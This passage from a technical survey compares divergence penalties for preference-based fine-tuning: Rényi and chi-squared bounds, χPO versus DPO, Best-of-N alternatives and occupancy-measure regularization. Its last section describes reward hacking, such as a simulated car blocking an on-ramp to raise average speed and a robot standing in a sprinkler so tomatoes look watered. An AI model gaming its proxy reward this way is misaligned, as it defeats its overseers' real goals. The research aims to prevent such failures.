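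The search covered only Starling and a tiny fraction of possible texts, and both reward models are small by current standards. A light-tailed proxy reward suggests, but does not prove, that its errors have light tails. Strictly, a model with a limited response length can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards are bounded, but the theorem is still relevant in practice if the errors resemble a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach.

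The tests do not explain ordinary overoptimization, because it also occurs with light-tailed reward models. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between the error and the true reward. Heavy tails can make a KL penalty fail, but there is little evidence that they cause most of the failures seen so far.

### Divergences for heavier tails

A chi-squared penalty bounds the damage only if the mean squared error is finite. If the chance of an error above t fell only as t⁻¹·⁵, a policy could keep χ² fixed and still have an unbounded average error. Hölder's inequality shows that bounding the damage would then require a limit on the average of u^α for some α above 3.

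Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order α, which is log E_ref[u^α]/(α − 1). It approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1, and equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2. They study errors whose tails fall roughly as exp(−t^θ). When θ is between 0 and 1, every power of the error has a finite average but the exponential moments are infinite. A fixed limit on the Rényi divergence then keeps the reward finite, but a fixed limit on KL does not.

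Limiting a divergence to a fixed budget differs from penalizing it with a fixed coefficient. With the t⁻³ tail, a policy that gives half its probability to errors above t has an order-2 Rényi divergence of only about 3 log t, while its average error grows in proportion to t. Subtracting a constant multiple of this divergence therefore does not keep the average error bounded. Subtracting a multiple of χ² does, because χ² grows as t³, faster than the error.

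In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with adversarial token sequences, Zhang and colleagues found that higher-order Rényi regularization inflated the tail less than KL did. It also kept the proxy reward more closely aligned with a gold reward.

Hsu and colleagues choose the strength of pessimism separately for each prompt by estimating the shape of the reward tail from the candidate responses and then picking a divergence between KL and chi-squared. Their method outperformed fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests across a range of models. However, their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a "heavy tail" in their model means many responses score near the maximum. Their experiments therefore do not test the unbounded errors in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues.

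### A penalty as a worst-case reward

The KL and chi-squared bounds are both instances of convex duality. For a convex function f, define its conjugate f*(s) as the largest value of us − f(u) over all u ≥ 0. Since us can never exceed f(u) + f*(s), averaging over the reference policy gives, for any reward change Δ,

E_π[Δ] ≤ β D_f + β E_ref[f*(Δ/β)],

where D_f is the divergence. For suitable f, the worst choice of Δ makes the two sides equal. The penalized objective can therefore be written as

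E_π[r] − β D_f = min over Δ of {E_π[r − Δ] + β E_ref[f*(Δ/β)]}.

This is a game against an imagined adversary who lowers the reward of each response by Δ(y) and pays a price for doing so. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out the game for KL and for the alpha family. For reverse KL, they show that the price amounts to the constraint

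E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

(Their β is the reciprocal of the coefficient used here.) Under the constraint, the adversary can lower some rewards only by raising others. The worst reward change is Δ = β log u, so the adversary lowers the rewards of responses that tuning has made more likely and raises the rewards of those it has made less likely. At the optimal policy, the adjusted reward r − β log u is the same for every response, so shifting probability among responses would not increase its expected value.

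The adversary lowers a response's reward by β(f'(u) − f'(1)) relative to that of a response whose probability has not changed. The same quantity limits how far a rare response's probability can rise. The reduction in reward grows linearly with u under chi-squared but never exceeds β under forward KL.

The game also bounds the damage from errors that no adversary chose. Setting Δ = e shows that the true reward is at least the penalized proxy objective minus a term that depends on the errors. For reverse KL with the best constant offset, this term is β log E_ref[exp(e/β)]. For the chi-squared penalty, it is at most E_ref[e] + E_ref[e²]/(2β).

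In the three-response example, with both policies retuned to a proxy reward of 0.451, reverse KL guarantees a true reward of at least 0.12, and the actual value is 0.17. Chi-squared guarantees at least 0.17, and the actual value is 0.25. Calculating these guarantees requires the errors' moments under the reference policy, which can be estimated from labels on reference responses. An exponential moment is harder to estimate than a mean square because a few rare errors can dominate it.

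A forward KL penalty bounds the damage from reward errors only if the errors have an upper limit, so it provides no bound even when they are normally distributed. A policy can move 1% of its probability to responses that are arbitrarily rare under the reference policy and arbitrarily overrated, with a forward KL of only about 0.01.

### Guarantees for f-divergences as a class

Other theoretical work examines how much data is needed to come close to the optimum of the penalized objective. Because the objective is curved near its optimum, a small error in the estimated reward shifts the policy slightly and causes a loss in the objective proportional to the square of the error. Squared estimation errors typically shrink as 1/n with n samples, so the loss does too. Without a penalty, the loss usually shrinks only as 1/√n.

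Wu and colleagues apply this to online learning. In each round, their first algorithm collects a preference between a response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, refits the reward, adds a bonus for uncertain responses and computes the new optimal policy. The loss in round t is of order 1/t, so the total loss after T rounds is of order log T. The total also grows with 1/β, with the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions and with the eluder dimension, which measures how long new observations can remain surprising.

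The uncertainty bonus takes a lot of computation. A second algorithm does without the bonus by sampling more often where a small change in reward would change the policy most. Its gap to the optimum falls as 1/T once T is large. In simulations it did better than the algorithm with the bonus, though sampling from the current best policy was also competitive. The theory requires every response to have nonzero probability, which excludes pure chi-squared and total variation.

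*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies learning from a fixed dataset sampled from the reference policy. For reverse KL, getting within ε of the penalized optimum takes on the order of 1/(βε) samples, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy. The paper's algorithm achieves this by subtracting an uncertainty term from the estimated reward. The paper also proves that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable, although this lower bound measures coverage differently.

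If f is strongly convex, with f'' ≥ α for some α > 0, the number of samples required is on the order of 1/(αβε), with no coverage factor or uncertainty term. Chi-squared and mixed chi-squared meet this condition, but neither KL divergence does, because f'' approaches zero at large density ratios. The proof bounds the loss by a constant times E_ref[e²]/(αβ), where the average is over reference responses, the same ones that are in the dataset. In tests on small decision problems and MNIST handwritten digits, changing the reference policy's coverage affected learning more under KL than under chi-squared.

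The constants in these results all come from 1/f''(u), which measures how far the density ratio moves when the reward changes. Wu and colleagues' first bound uses the largest value of 1/(u f''(u)), the sensitivity discussed earlier. Their second also uses the reference average of 1/f''(u), and Zhao and colleagues use its largest value, 1/α. With chi-squared now defined to include the factor of one half, the constants are:

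| Divergence | Largest 1/(u f''(u)) | Reference average of 1/f''(u) | Largest 1/f''(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | Unlimited |
| Forward KL | Largest density ratio | Coverage coefficient | Unlimited |
| Mixed chi-squared | Below 1 | At most 1/2 | 1 |
| Chi-squared | Not covered | Not covered | 1 |

A smaller constant means the penalized optimum is learned faster, but that optimum may have a low true reward. In the three-response example, the chi-squared policy trained on the faulty proxy at β = 0.5 comes within 0.09 of the best penalized true reward. Its unpenalized true reward is only 0.25, while always giving the good response would earn 1. Even training on the correct reward with the same penalty would give only 0.25.

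Zhao and colleagues' result can be turned into a guarantee on unpenalized true reward, but coming close to a policy π′ then again takes more samples when the reference data cover π′ poorly. A policy within ε of the penalized optimum can fall short of π′ by up to ε plus the penalty on π′, which is (β/2)χ²(π′). Keeping that penalty to at most ε requires β to be at most 2ε/χ²(π′), and with β at that limit the number of samples needed grows as χ²(π′)/ε². This matches the 1/ε² rate that Zhao and colleagues give as the minimum for unpenalized reward.

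## Chi-squared preference optimization

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) builds the mixed chi-squared penalty into a DPO-style loss. Huang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and revised the paper in 2025. Unlike DPO, χPO has a proof that the trained policy can compete with any policy that the reference data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

### From log u to u + log u

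The KL term in the mixed penalty keeps every probability positive, which a DPO-style loss requires. The link is φ(u) = u + log u. Putting φ where DPO has the logarithm gives

L_χPO = −E[log σ(clip(βφ(u_w) − βφ(u_l)))],

where u_w and u_l are the density ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. The clipping step cuts the difference off at 2R and −2R, where R is the range of the true reward. No two true rewards differ by more than R, so training gains nothing from pushing an implied gap beyond these limits.

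The added u reduces how far the policy must move to express a reward gap. Suppose β is 0.5 and a response deserves a reward 3 points above that of a response whose probability has not changed. DPO must make the higher-reward response e⁶, or about 403, times as likely as it was under the reference policy. χPO must satisfy u + log u = 7, which gives a ratio of only about 5.3. In general, the ratio is limited to exp(R/β) under reverse KL and to about 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty.

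Unlike DPO, χPO multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by 1 + u, where u is the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. At the start of training, u is 1 for both responses, so χPO's updates match those of DPO with twice the β. The factor can later become very large because small changes in each token's probability multiply across the response. If training makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, log u is 9.8 but u is about 17,000. Huang and colleagues report that such ratios sometimes made training unstable, and they used a milder link function in their experiments.

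### The guarantee and its conditions

Let π̂ be the trained policy, π′ any policy to compare it with, and J the true reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ V e^(2R) √(C(π′) log(|Π|/δ)/n) + βC(π′) + V² e^(4R) log(|Π|/δ)/(βn).

Here n is the number of preference pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, C(π′) is the coverage coefficient and V is a limit on implied reward gaps. With the best β, all three terms shrink as √(C(π′)/n). Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy among the candidates, even when π′ is well covered.

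The theorem assumes that the reference policy generated both responses in every pair and that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also assumes *realizability*, meaning that the candidates include the optimal policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty. Finally, no candidate may imply a reward gap larger than V between two responses to the same prompt.

The limit V keeps every candidate's density ratio below roughly V/β, but that bound alone is not enough to give an error that falls as n^(−1/2). Balancing it against the bias term βC(π′) gives only n^(−1/3). The assumption is also mild under the mixed penalty, whose optimal policy already satisfies such a limit, unlike the optimal policy under reverse KL.

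The factor e^(2R) is a serious practical limitation. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which large reward gaps are hard to tell apart. A gap of 5 gives the better response a 99.3% chance of winning, and a gap of 6 gives it 99.8%. Raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of pairs the bound requires by about nine million, even if V stays the same. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the error scales with coverage and data, but gives little guidance on how many pairs a developer should collect.

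Developers also cannot calculate the best β, because it depends on C(π′) and they do not know how well their data cover the policy they are looking for. If they choose β without knowing this, the number of pairs needed grows with C(π′)² instead of C(π′), so a coverage coefficient of 100 multiplies the number by 10,000 instead of 100. Huang and colleagues prove that, for policies built from a class of reward functions, a single β achieves the better rate against every π′ at once, but they know of no way to find it from data.

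### Bias against overoptimization

The proof treats χPO as fitting the implied reward r̂(y) = βφ(û(y)), where û is the density ratio of π̂. Maximum likelihood makes this reward accurate on pairs from the reference policy. The mean squared error of its reward gaps, τ², shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The next step is to show that π̂ is pessimistic about its own reward, although χPO never computes a penalty. For any convex f, the curve lies above its tangent at û:

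f(u) ≥ f(û) + f'(û)(u − û).

Averaging over reference responses, multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_π̂[r̂] − βD_f(π̂) ≥ E_π[r̂] − βD_f(π)

for every policy π. So π̂ maximizes the penalized objective for the reward it implies. The same is true of DPO with a reverse KL penalty. The two methods part ways when the implied reward is wrong.

The shortfall has two sources. One is bias, because the penalized objective may undervalue π′ by at most about √(C(π′)τ²) + βC(π′). The other is overoptimization, where the objective overvalues π̂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the chi-squared penalty offsets all but about τ + τ²/β of the reward error under π̂, for any π̂. A reverse KL penalty does not guarantee this.

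Raising β increases the bias and reduces the overoptimization error. The two balance when β is about τ/√C(π′).

### Four responses and a second prompt

In the earlier four-response example, suppose again that the data contain neither rare response and that the fitted reward ranks the two in the wrong order. The data then can't identify the best response. But the reference policy gives the ordinary response half the time, so a policy that always gives it has a coverage coefficient of only 2, and a pessimistic method should come close to that policy's reward of 1/2.

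With n = 1,000, the two methods give:

| Quantity | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the worthless rare response at β = 0.032 | 99.99% | 0.8% |
| Probability of the ordinary response at β = 0.032 | 0.01% | 99.2% |
| Shortfall from the ordinary response's reward at β = 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| Smallest shortfall at any β | 0.030 | 0.003 |

DPO does well in this example if β is larger. At β = 1/log n, which is 0.145 when n is 1,000, its shortfall is only about 1/√n. To rule out this fix, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally common prompt on which both candidate rewards agree. The ordinary response to it has a reward of log 2/(2 log n), or about 0.05 for the same n, and all other responses have a reward of zero. If β is at least 1/(2 log n), this reward is too small for DPO to give the ordinary response a probability above two thirds. If β is smaller, DPO fails on the first prompt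 as before.

No β works well for DPO on this construction. Its average shortfall is at least 1/16 when β is below 1/(2 log n) and at least log 2/(16 log n) when β is above that threshold. With the best β for each method, increasing n from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduces the shortfall from 0.025 to 0.006 for DPO and from 0.007 to 0.00003 for χPO. DPO with a supervised likelihood term also fails on this construction.

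This is a worst case, in which the data contain neither rare response and the fitting procedure breaks the tie the wrong way. The construction also changes with n, because the small reward on the second prompt shrinks as n grows.

The first prompt also shows a known quirk of DPO, which is that training can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. When β is below 1/(2 log n), DPO makes every response in the data less likely and moves the probability to a response that no labeler saw. χPO instead raises the probability of the ordinary response.

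### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters. They trained on about 93,000 preference pairs with three random seeds. GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries of 512 posts with those in the fine-tuning dataset. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors.

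| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

χPO and DPO perform indistinguishably at β = 0.05 and one epoch, which Huang and colleagues consider a standard setup for DPO. χPO does better with longer training or a weaker penalty, where DPO collapses, but χPO still lost about eight points between two and four epochs at β = 0.05. χPO is therefore less sensitive to a bad setting, but the table does not show that it beats DPO at a good one.

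At the same β, χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence, so some of its robustness may come from stronger regularization. A separate comparison is needed to determine whether any gain remains after tuning.

For stability, Huang and colleagues replaced the chi-squared link φ in these runs with u^a + γ log u, limiting the exponent to prevent numerical overflow. They searched over a = 1/4 or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1. The paper's settings list 1.25 and 2.00, which are apparently values of 1 + a, the order of the divergence. If so, only the two-epoch run at β = 0.05 used chi-squared, and the other five χPO results used a = 1/4. DPO had no equivalent parameters to search over.

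Under the milder link, u^(1/4) is only 11.5 for the 200-token response with a density ratio of about 17,000, close to the logarithm's 9.8. With a reward range of 1 and β = 0.05, the density ratio can reach about 21 under chi-squared, 190,000 under the milder link and 485 million under reverse KL. Huang and colleagues state that the milder penalties also have guarantees based on the coverage of a single policy, but that their error bounds shrink more slowly as n grows.

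### When other models wrote the responses

χPO uses the density ratio to the reference policy as a measure of how well the data cover a response. This makes sense only if the reference policy generated the data. Developers often train on responses from other models, whose probabilities they cannot compute. Labels may then cover a response well even though the reference policy rarely produces it, and χPO would penalize it without need. It would also trust responses that the reference policy favors but no labeler has judged.

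Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, tested χPO under these conditions by training on UltraFeedback, which contains responses from many models, including GPT-4. They measured how often each tuned model's answers beat those of the model it started from on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, using each method's best epoch. χPO won 70.7% of comparisons when tuning Llama-3-8B and 82.8% when tuning Mistral-7B, while DPO with a supervised term won 69.7% and 72.4%, respectively.

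The paper's own method, PEPO, did better than both, with 76.1% and 87.2%. It trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and favors responses to which all of them assign high probability, so it relies on disagreement between the policies instead of the density ratio. Its guarantee does not require knowing where the responses came from. For small problems with finitely many prompts and responses, the number of pairs it needs grows with the reward range R only as e^R, compared with e^(4R) for χPO. The tradeoff is that this number also grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses, which, taken literally, makes it far too large for free text.

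Barla and colleagues were testing a rival method, so their ranking needs confirmation. They attribute PEPO's lead to the mismatch between the data and the reference policy. They expect the gap to narrow when the reference policy generates the data, and they set up a synthetic decision problem to check this. Their language-model comparison shows that χPO can greatly improve models of 7 to 8 billion parameters over their starting points, even where its theorem does not apply.

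*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) extends the approach to data that include ratings of responses as well as comparisons between them. Its analysis combines the implied reward with an estimate from the ratings and uses both chi-squared and KL penalties. The resulting guarantee again depends on how well the data cover a single policy.

### Noisy and private labels

χPO inherits another weakness from DPO, its sensitivity to wrong labels. Both minimize −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. If the model is 99.99% sure of a preference and the label is wrong, the loss is 9.2, and it has no upper limit as confidence grows. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, replace it with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, which never exceeds 1. The link function and the clipping step stay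 the same.

The squared loss also suits *randomized response*, a way of protecting labelers' privacy. Before a label leaves the labeler, a random procedure flips it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), where a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, it flips 27% of labels. If the two possible labels are 1 and −1, flipping divides the average label by

c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1),

which is 2.16 at ε = 1. Square χPO multiplies each private label by c, which makes the labels correct on average again but noisier.

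Suppose that, in addition, someone replaces a share α of the labels with arbitrary ones. If this happens before randomized response, the shortfall from π′ is at most, up to a constant,

κ(c√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √α), where κ = e^(2R)(V/R)√C(π′).

Privacy at ε = 1 thus multiplies the number of pairs needed by c², or about 4.7. If the corruption comes after randomized response, √α becomes √(cα). The order matters because the random flips no longer dilute the corrupted labels, so multiplying by c amplifies them. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that later corruption does more harm, although Zhou and colleagues believe it does.

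More data does not remove the corruption term, and κ makes it large. With R = 1 and perfect coverage, κ is at least 7.4, so even if the constant is 1, 2% corruption gives a limit above the whole reward range. Zhou and colleagues think a finer analysis could replace √α with α. The theory is more useful without corruption, because the error then falls as 1/√n. The best earlier result for a DPO variant with randomly flipped labels was n^(−1/4), and only for linear rewards.

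Privacy has a smaller downside if a trusted party holds the raw data. The factor c becomes 1 + 1/√ε, which is 4.2 instead of 20 at ε = 0.1. The algorithm for this setting picks a policy at random, with probability proportional to exp(−εL/8), where L is the policy's total squared loss. Nobody can do this efficiently for language models, and Zhou and colleagues present it as a theoretical benchmark.

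### Preferences without a reward

The guarantees so far assume that a single reward explains every comparison. Real preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The usual goal is then a *minimax winner*, a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent.

Huang and colleagues prove that covering one good policy is no longer enough. They construct two problems that differ only in the true preferences. In each, some minimax winner has a density ratio of at most 2, so the data cover it well. Yet with any amount of data, every algorithm has an average error of at least 1/8 on one of the two problems. The error is the *duality gap*, which is the most an opponent could gain against the policy plus the most the policy could gain by changing its own play. Certain victory counts as 1 and certain defeat as −1. Knowing that a policy has no strong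 opponent also requires information about the opponents, which the data may not cover.

Their iterative version of χPO therefore needs more coverage. It first fits a preference model to the data, then trains by self-play. In each round, responses are rewarded for beating a response from the current policy under the fitted model. The update uses the link u + log u and a second penalty that keeps the new policy near the previous one. The method returns the average of the policies from all rounds. This average has a small duality gap if, for every policy, the reference data cover at least one near-best opponent. That condition is stronger than coverage of a single policy but weaker than coverage of all policies. Zhou and colleagues adapt the method to noisy and private labels by changing only how it fits the preference model.

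### A penalty on an explicit reward model

Chi-squared can also replace reverse KL in the older pipeline, which fits a reward model first. Huang and colleagues analyze a version that subtracts

β π(y)/(π_ref(y) + ηπ(y))

from the reward of each response. When η is zero, this is β times the density ratio. A positive η stops the term from exceeding β/η, so a few extreme ratios cannot dominate an estimate from a limited set of prompts. Their theorem allows η up to β/(8R), at which the deduction can never exceed 8R.

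The guarantee depends on C(π′) in the same way as χPO's but does not involve V, because developers can limit the range of an explicit reward model directly. It adds one error from training the policy on a limited number of prompts and another from stopping short of the optimum. Developers can reduce the first by adding unlabeled prompts, which are cheap to collect. The second may matter more for language models, and the theorem does not bound it. The analysis of this version is purely theoretical.

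### Selecting responses at inference time

A developer can also apply the chi-squared penalty without training the model. The common way to use a reward model at inference time is *Best-of-N*: the model generates N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show why a larger N can make the result worse. For a given prompt, let τ now be the reward model's root mean squared error on reference responses. Up to a constant, the shortfall from π′ is at most

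R C(π′) log(R/τ)/N + τ√N.

Drawing more samples raises the chance of including a good response, but also of including an overrated one. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be as large as τ^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. With τ = 0.01, that is about 0.05. No method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about τ√C(π′), which is 0.01 for the same τ when coverage is perfect.

The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm draws a response approximately from the optimal chi-squared policy. It needs no KL term because it doesn't have to recover a reward from the policy, so the policy can give some responses zero probability. The algorithm generates N responses, estimates the reward r̂ of each, and finds the number λ for which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average to one. It then goes through the responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.

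Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and β is 0.2. Then λ is 0.4, and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The method returns the top response with probability 3/4 and the second-best with probability 1/4, whereas Best-of-4 always returns the top one.

This separates the amount of computation from the strength of the penalty. Once N is large enough for a given β, the guarantee no longer depends on N, and with β near τ/√C(π′) it matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. The chi-squared penalty also makes the sampling practical, because the required N grows roughly as R/β. Sampling from the reverse KL solution in the same way takes on the order of exp(R/β) responses. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, chi-squared needs about 20 responses and reverse KL about 485 million, before constants and logarithmic factors.

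Huang, Block and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism, the chi-squared method, on mathematics and science questions with four reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They gave Best-of-N 8,192 responses per question and chose the best β for InferenceTimePessimism. The next table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with InferenceTimePessimism first and Best-of-N second.

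| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM (2B) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3B) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The chi-squared method did better than Best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest gain came on GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where Best-of-N gave worse answers than the base model. The setup also favored the chi-squared method, since it used the best β for that method but fixed N at a value large enough to cause overoptimization.

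Huang, Block and colleagues offer a reason for the many near ties. Answers in these tests are either right or wrong, and the best policy that keeps the reference proportions among correct answers raises the probability of each by the same factor. Its largest density ratio therefore equals its average one, which makes Best-of-N with a well-chosen N close to optimal already. They expect a larger advantage over Best-of-N when correct answers vary in quality, for example when graders judge a whole proof and not only its final result.

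## Constraining where a policy goes with occupancy measures

The penalties discussed so far compare how two policies respond to the same prompt, so they can miss differences that build up over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply the chi-squared penalty to occupancy measures.

### How small changes in actions add up

In the diabetes simulator, the policy repeatedly reads a simulated patient's glucose history and chooses an insulin dose. Slightly low doses do a lot of harm because the extra glucose carries over to the next step and accumulates.

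The occupancy measure captures the accumulated effect. For a state s and an action a, it is

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E_π[Σ γᵗ · 1(s_t = s and a_t = a)],

where the sum runs over time steps t and 1(·) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to one. A policy's discounted reward, scaled by the same factor, is the average reward under its occupancy measure.

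Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action distributions cannot give a general guarantee against this kind of drift. Their proof uses an environment with a good state, where the true reward is 1, and a bad state, where it is −1. The proxy reward swaps these values. Two other states, where the rewards agree, keep the proxy and true rewards positively correlated overall. At each step in the good state, the reference policy moves permanently to the bad state with probability 1 − γ, and a second policy does so with twice that probability.

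With γ = 0.99 and a correlation of 0.5, the two probabilities are 1% and 2%. The second policy's proxy reward is 0.083 higher than the reference policy's, and its true reward is 0.083 lower. Yet the reverse KL between the policies' actions, averaged over discounted steps, is 0.0003. As γ approaches 1, this divergence approaches zero while the loss of true reward remains. So for any continuous f-divergence between actions and any fixed way of scaling it, some environment contains a policy that improves the penalized objective while lowering the true reward.

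This result depends on averaging the penalty over steps. Without the factor 1 − γ, the discounted sum of the reverse KL at each step is always at least as large as the reverse KL between the occupancy measures (0.033 and 0.014 in the example). A summed action penalty is therefore strict enough to detect the drift, but it also penalizes differences in actions that lead to the same states, so a coefficient that prevents harmful drift may also prevent useful changes.

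### Correlated proxies and reward hacking

A guarantee needs some assumption about the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy is *r-correlated*, meaning that its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over states and actions drawn from the reference policy's occupancy measure. (Here r is a correlation, not a reward.) The proxy can still be arbitrarily wrong about situations that the reference policy never reaches.

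They say *reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns a lower true reward than the reference policy. The reference policy is a natural threshold because a developer could have kept using it.

Their traffic simulator fits this definition. A few automated cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is higher for shorter commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the proxy is optimized, an automated car learns to stop on the on-ramp and block everyone behind it. Highway traffic then flows faster, but the cars on the ramp never reach their destinations.

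Learned rewards can also satisfy the definition. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's states and actions is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation between the learned and true rewards is at least 0.9.

### The lower bound on true reward

Let J and J̃ be a policy's average true and proxy rewards under its occupancy measure. Let σ_true and σ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The density ratio u is now μ_π/μ_ref, and χ² is the reference average of (u − 1)², without the factor of one half. For every policy that stays within the states and actions the reference policy can reach,

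(J(π) − J(π_ref))/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(J̃(π) − J̃(π_ref))/σ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The proof standardizes both rewards and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its average under π.

Maximizing this lower bound is the same as maximizing

J̃(π) − σ√(1 − r²) · √χ².

The penalty weight σ√(1 − r²) grows as the correlation weakens. A developer can measure σ by running the reference policy, but estimating r requires true-reward labels for some of that policy's behavior. The reference policy scores zero on the bound, so a policy that maximizes the bound exactly scores at least zero and cannot be reward hacking.

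The earlier three-response example can serve as a one-step test. Its correlation is 0.68 and the penalty weight is 0.30. The optimal policy drops the common response and gives the good one 67% probability and the overrated one 33%. The bound guarantees a true reward of at least 0.49, and the actual value is 0.67, up from 0.09 under the reference policy. This policy exploits the proxy a third of the time, but it is not reward hacking under the definition because its true reward is still higher than the reference policy's.

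It moves so far because of the square root. Going twice as far in the same direction doubles both the gain in proxy reward and the penalty, so there is always an optimum either at the reference policy or at a point where some probability has fallen to zero.

The theorem does not guarantee improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, but the theorem's lower bound is not positive for any policy. The objective also rules out useful behavior that the reference policy never shows, because such behavior makes χ² infinite. The factor 1/r does not make weak proxies better, because the bound can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, and this multiplier is 0.63 for r = 0.9 and 0.27 for r = 0.5.

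### The algorithm

Laidlaw and colleagues call their algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). In language model research, ORPO usually means odds ratio preference optimization, an unrelated method that adds an odds-ratio term to supervised fine-tuning and uses no reference policy.

A program can compute a policy's action probabilities directly, but it has to estimate occupancy measures from samples. Each round of the algorithm has five steps:

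1. Run the current policy and the reference policy to collect the same number of trajectories from each.
2. Train a discriminator, a network d(s, a) that tells the two sets apart, by minimizing E_π[log(1 + exp(−d))] + E_ref[log(1 + exp(d))]. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs log u, the log of the occupancy ratio.
3. Estimate χ² as the average of exp(d) − 1 over the current policy's samples.
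4. Subtract β(exp(d) − 1)/√χ² from the proxy reward at each step, where β is the penalty weight.
5. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

The adjustment in step 4 follows from βu/√χ², the derivative of β√χ² with respect to the occupancy measure. Subtracting 1 from the ratio only shifts every reward by the same amount. For a KL penalty, step 4 subtracts βd instead.

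Exponentiating the discriminator's output can produce very large values. Laidlaw and colleagues drop the top and bottom 1% of values when they estimate χ², and they limit the size of the reward adjustment. Training failed with numerical errors without this limit, but making the limit ten times larger or smaller changed little. The limit weakens the link to the theorem because it caps the penalty on the states the reference policy visits least.

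### Results in five environments

The experiments cover the traffic and glucose simulators, a pandemic simulator, a chatbot and a small gridworld. In the pandemic simulator the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political downsides. In the gridworld a robot waters tomatoes, and standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of coefficients with five random seeds each. The table gives the median true reward and standard deviation at the best coefficient, with traffic and glucose values in thousands.

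| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| State chi-squared | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | – | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | – | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| Action KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
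| State KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | – | 7.07 ± 0.11 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | – | 6.86 ± 0.17 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
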